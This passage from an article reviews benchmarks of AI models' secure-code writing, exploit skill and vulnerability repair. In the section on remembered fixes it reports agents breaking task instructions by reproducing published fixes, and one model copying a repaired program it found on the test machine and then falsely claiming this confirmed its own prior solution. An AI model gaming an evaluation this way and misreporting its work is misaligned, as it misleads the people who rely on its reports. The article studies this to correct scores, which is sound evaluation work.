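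The August results include another model that improved at one skill but not the other. GLM-5.3's developer reported that it more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks, but it scored 23.8% on Semgrep's test, no better than GLM-5.2. Bigger improvements seem to raise both skills. Claude Opus 5 wrote far more working exploits than Opus 4.8 and also scored higher on Semgrep's test, at 65.6% compared with 23.6%.

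Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) had five models each scan the benchmark's most difficult project five times, and 19 of its 27 known flaws were not found in any scan. The models found the missing checks in the code for downloading files but overlooked the same mistake in the code for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep suggests that they had learned the textbook example, an insecure file download, rather than the general rule. An agent that repaired everything these models found would leave most of the flaws open and fail CWE-bench's S check, while an attacker could do plenty of damage with the eight flaws they found.

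### Whether newer models write safer code

Writing secure code differs from exploiting or fixing flaws because nobody tells the model that security matters. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured progress across three generations of models, testing 32 models from seven families. Each model wrote 100 answers to each of 119 short programming tasks, and the researchers ran functional and security tests on every program. They define the functionality-security gap as the share of programs that work minus the share that work and are secure.

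*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found that in every model family, the newest generation produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. The gap between the amount of working code and the amount that was also secure narrowed significantly in every family on at least one way of counting attempts, but no family closed it. Google's gap narrowed least because its models improved at writing working code almost as quickly as at writing secure code. The newest models from Google and OpenAI also made some memory and arithmetic mistakes that earlier versions had avoided, so an upgrade can make particular kinds of code less safe.

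Agents working on whole projects show a much wider gap. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* introduces a leaderboard based on SusVibes, an academic benchmark with 200 tasks covering 77 types of weakness. The table compares models run in the same harness, the coding product Cursor, and uses the corrected scores from *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026). The last column assumes that every secure answer also works.

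| Model in Cursor | Working | Secure | Gap in points | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 73.7 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 18.4% | 61.5 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 54.7 | 27% |
| GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 14.5% | 33.5 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.9% | 5.6% | 22.3 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 15.1% | 58.1 | 21% |

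The secure score rose from each version to the next in all three model families, so Endor Labs is too pessimistic about the totals when it concludes that agents are getting much better at writing working code but not safe code. Its conclusion is closer to the truth about how far users can trust working code from GPT and Gemini. About the same share of that code was secure in both generations, and the gap in points between the working and secure scores grew because the models completed more tasks. Claude's working code became safer, although roughly three-quarters of it still failed the security tests in the latest version.

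Strong exploit skill doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, one of the best models of its time at writing exploits, yet Fable 5 produced working and secure code on only 25.1% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models tend to use whatever approach the prompt or programming library offers. They advise developers to put secure library functions in the prompt and to repeat security checks after every change of model.

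### Fixes that models remember

Some of the apparent progress in security came from models recalling published fixes. After Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to set a record on Endor Labs' leaderboard, Compagna checked how the agents had reached their answers. Their instructions were to work out each solution from the code and not to recover an existing fix by any means. Across the leaderboard, he confirmed 182 violations, and in 137 of them the model had reproduced a published fix from its training data.

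The evidence was often clear. Some patches repeated comments hundreds of characters long, word for word, or included the CVE number of a flaw that the instructions did not identify. In a rarer case, Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of a program already installed on the test machine and copied its code exactly. It then wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had worked out on its own, but the log contained no earlier attempt at one.

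Removing these cases and correcting some scoring errors reduced Opus 4.8's results in Claude Code from 80.7% to 73.7% for working code and from 23.5% to 14.5% for secure code. That is a relative drop of less than a tenth for working code and more than a third for secure code. The true effect of memory could be larger, because a fix that a model remembers but writes differently goes undetected.

Fixes that a model has memorized won't help it repair flaws in a customer's private code. CWE-bench is closer to that situation because its vulnerabilities are new, and the researchers confirmed that each task's grader rejects the project's published fix for the original flaw. They have now released 100 of the 250 tasks with solutions. So far, models score about the same on these as on the 150 private tasks, with an average difference of 2.7 points. If future models do much better on the public tasks,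 the most likely explanation will be that they memorized the solutions.
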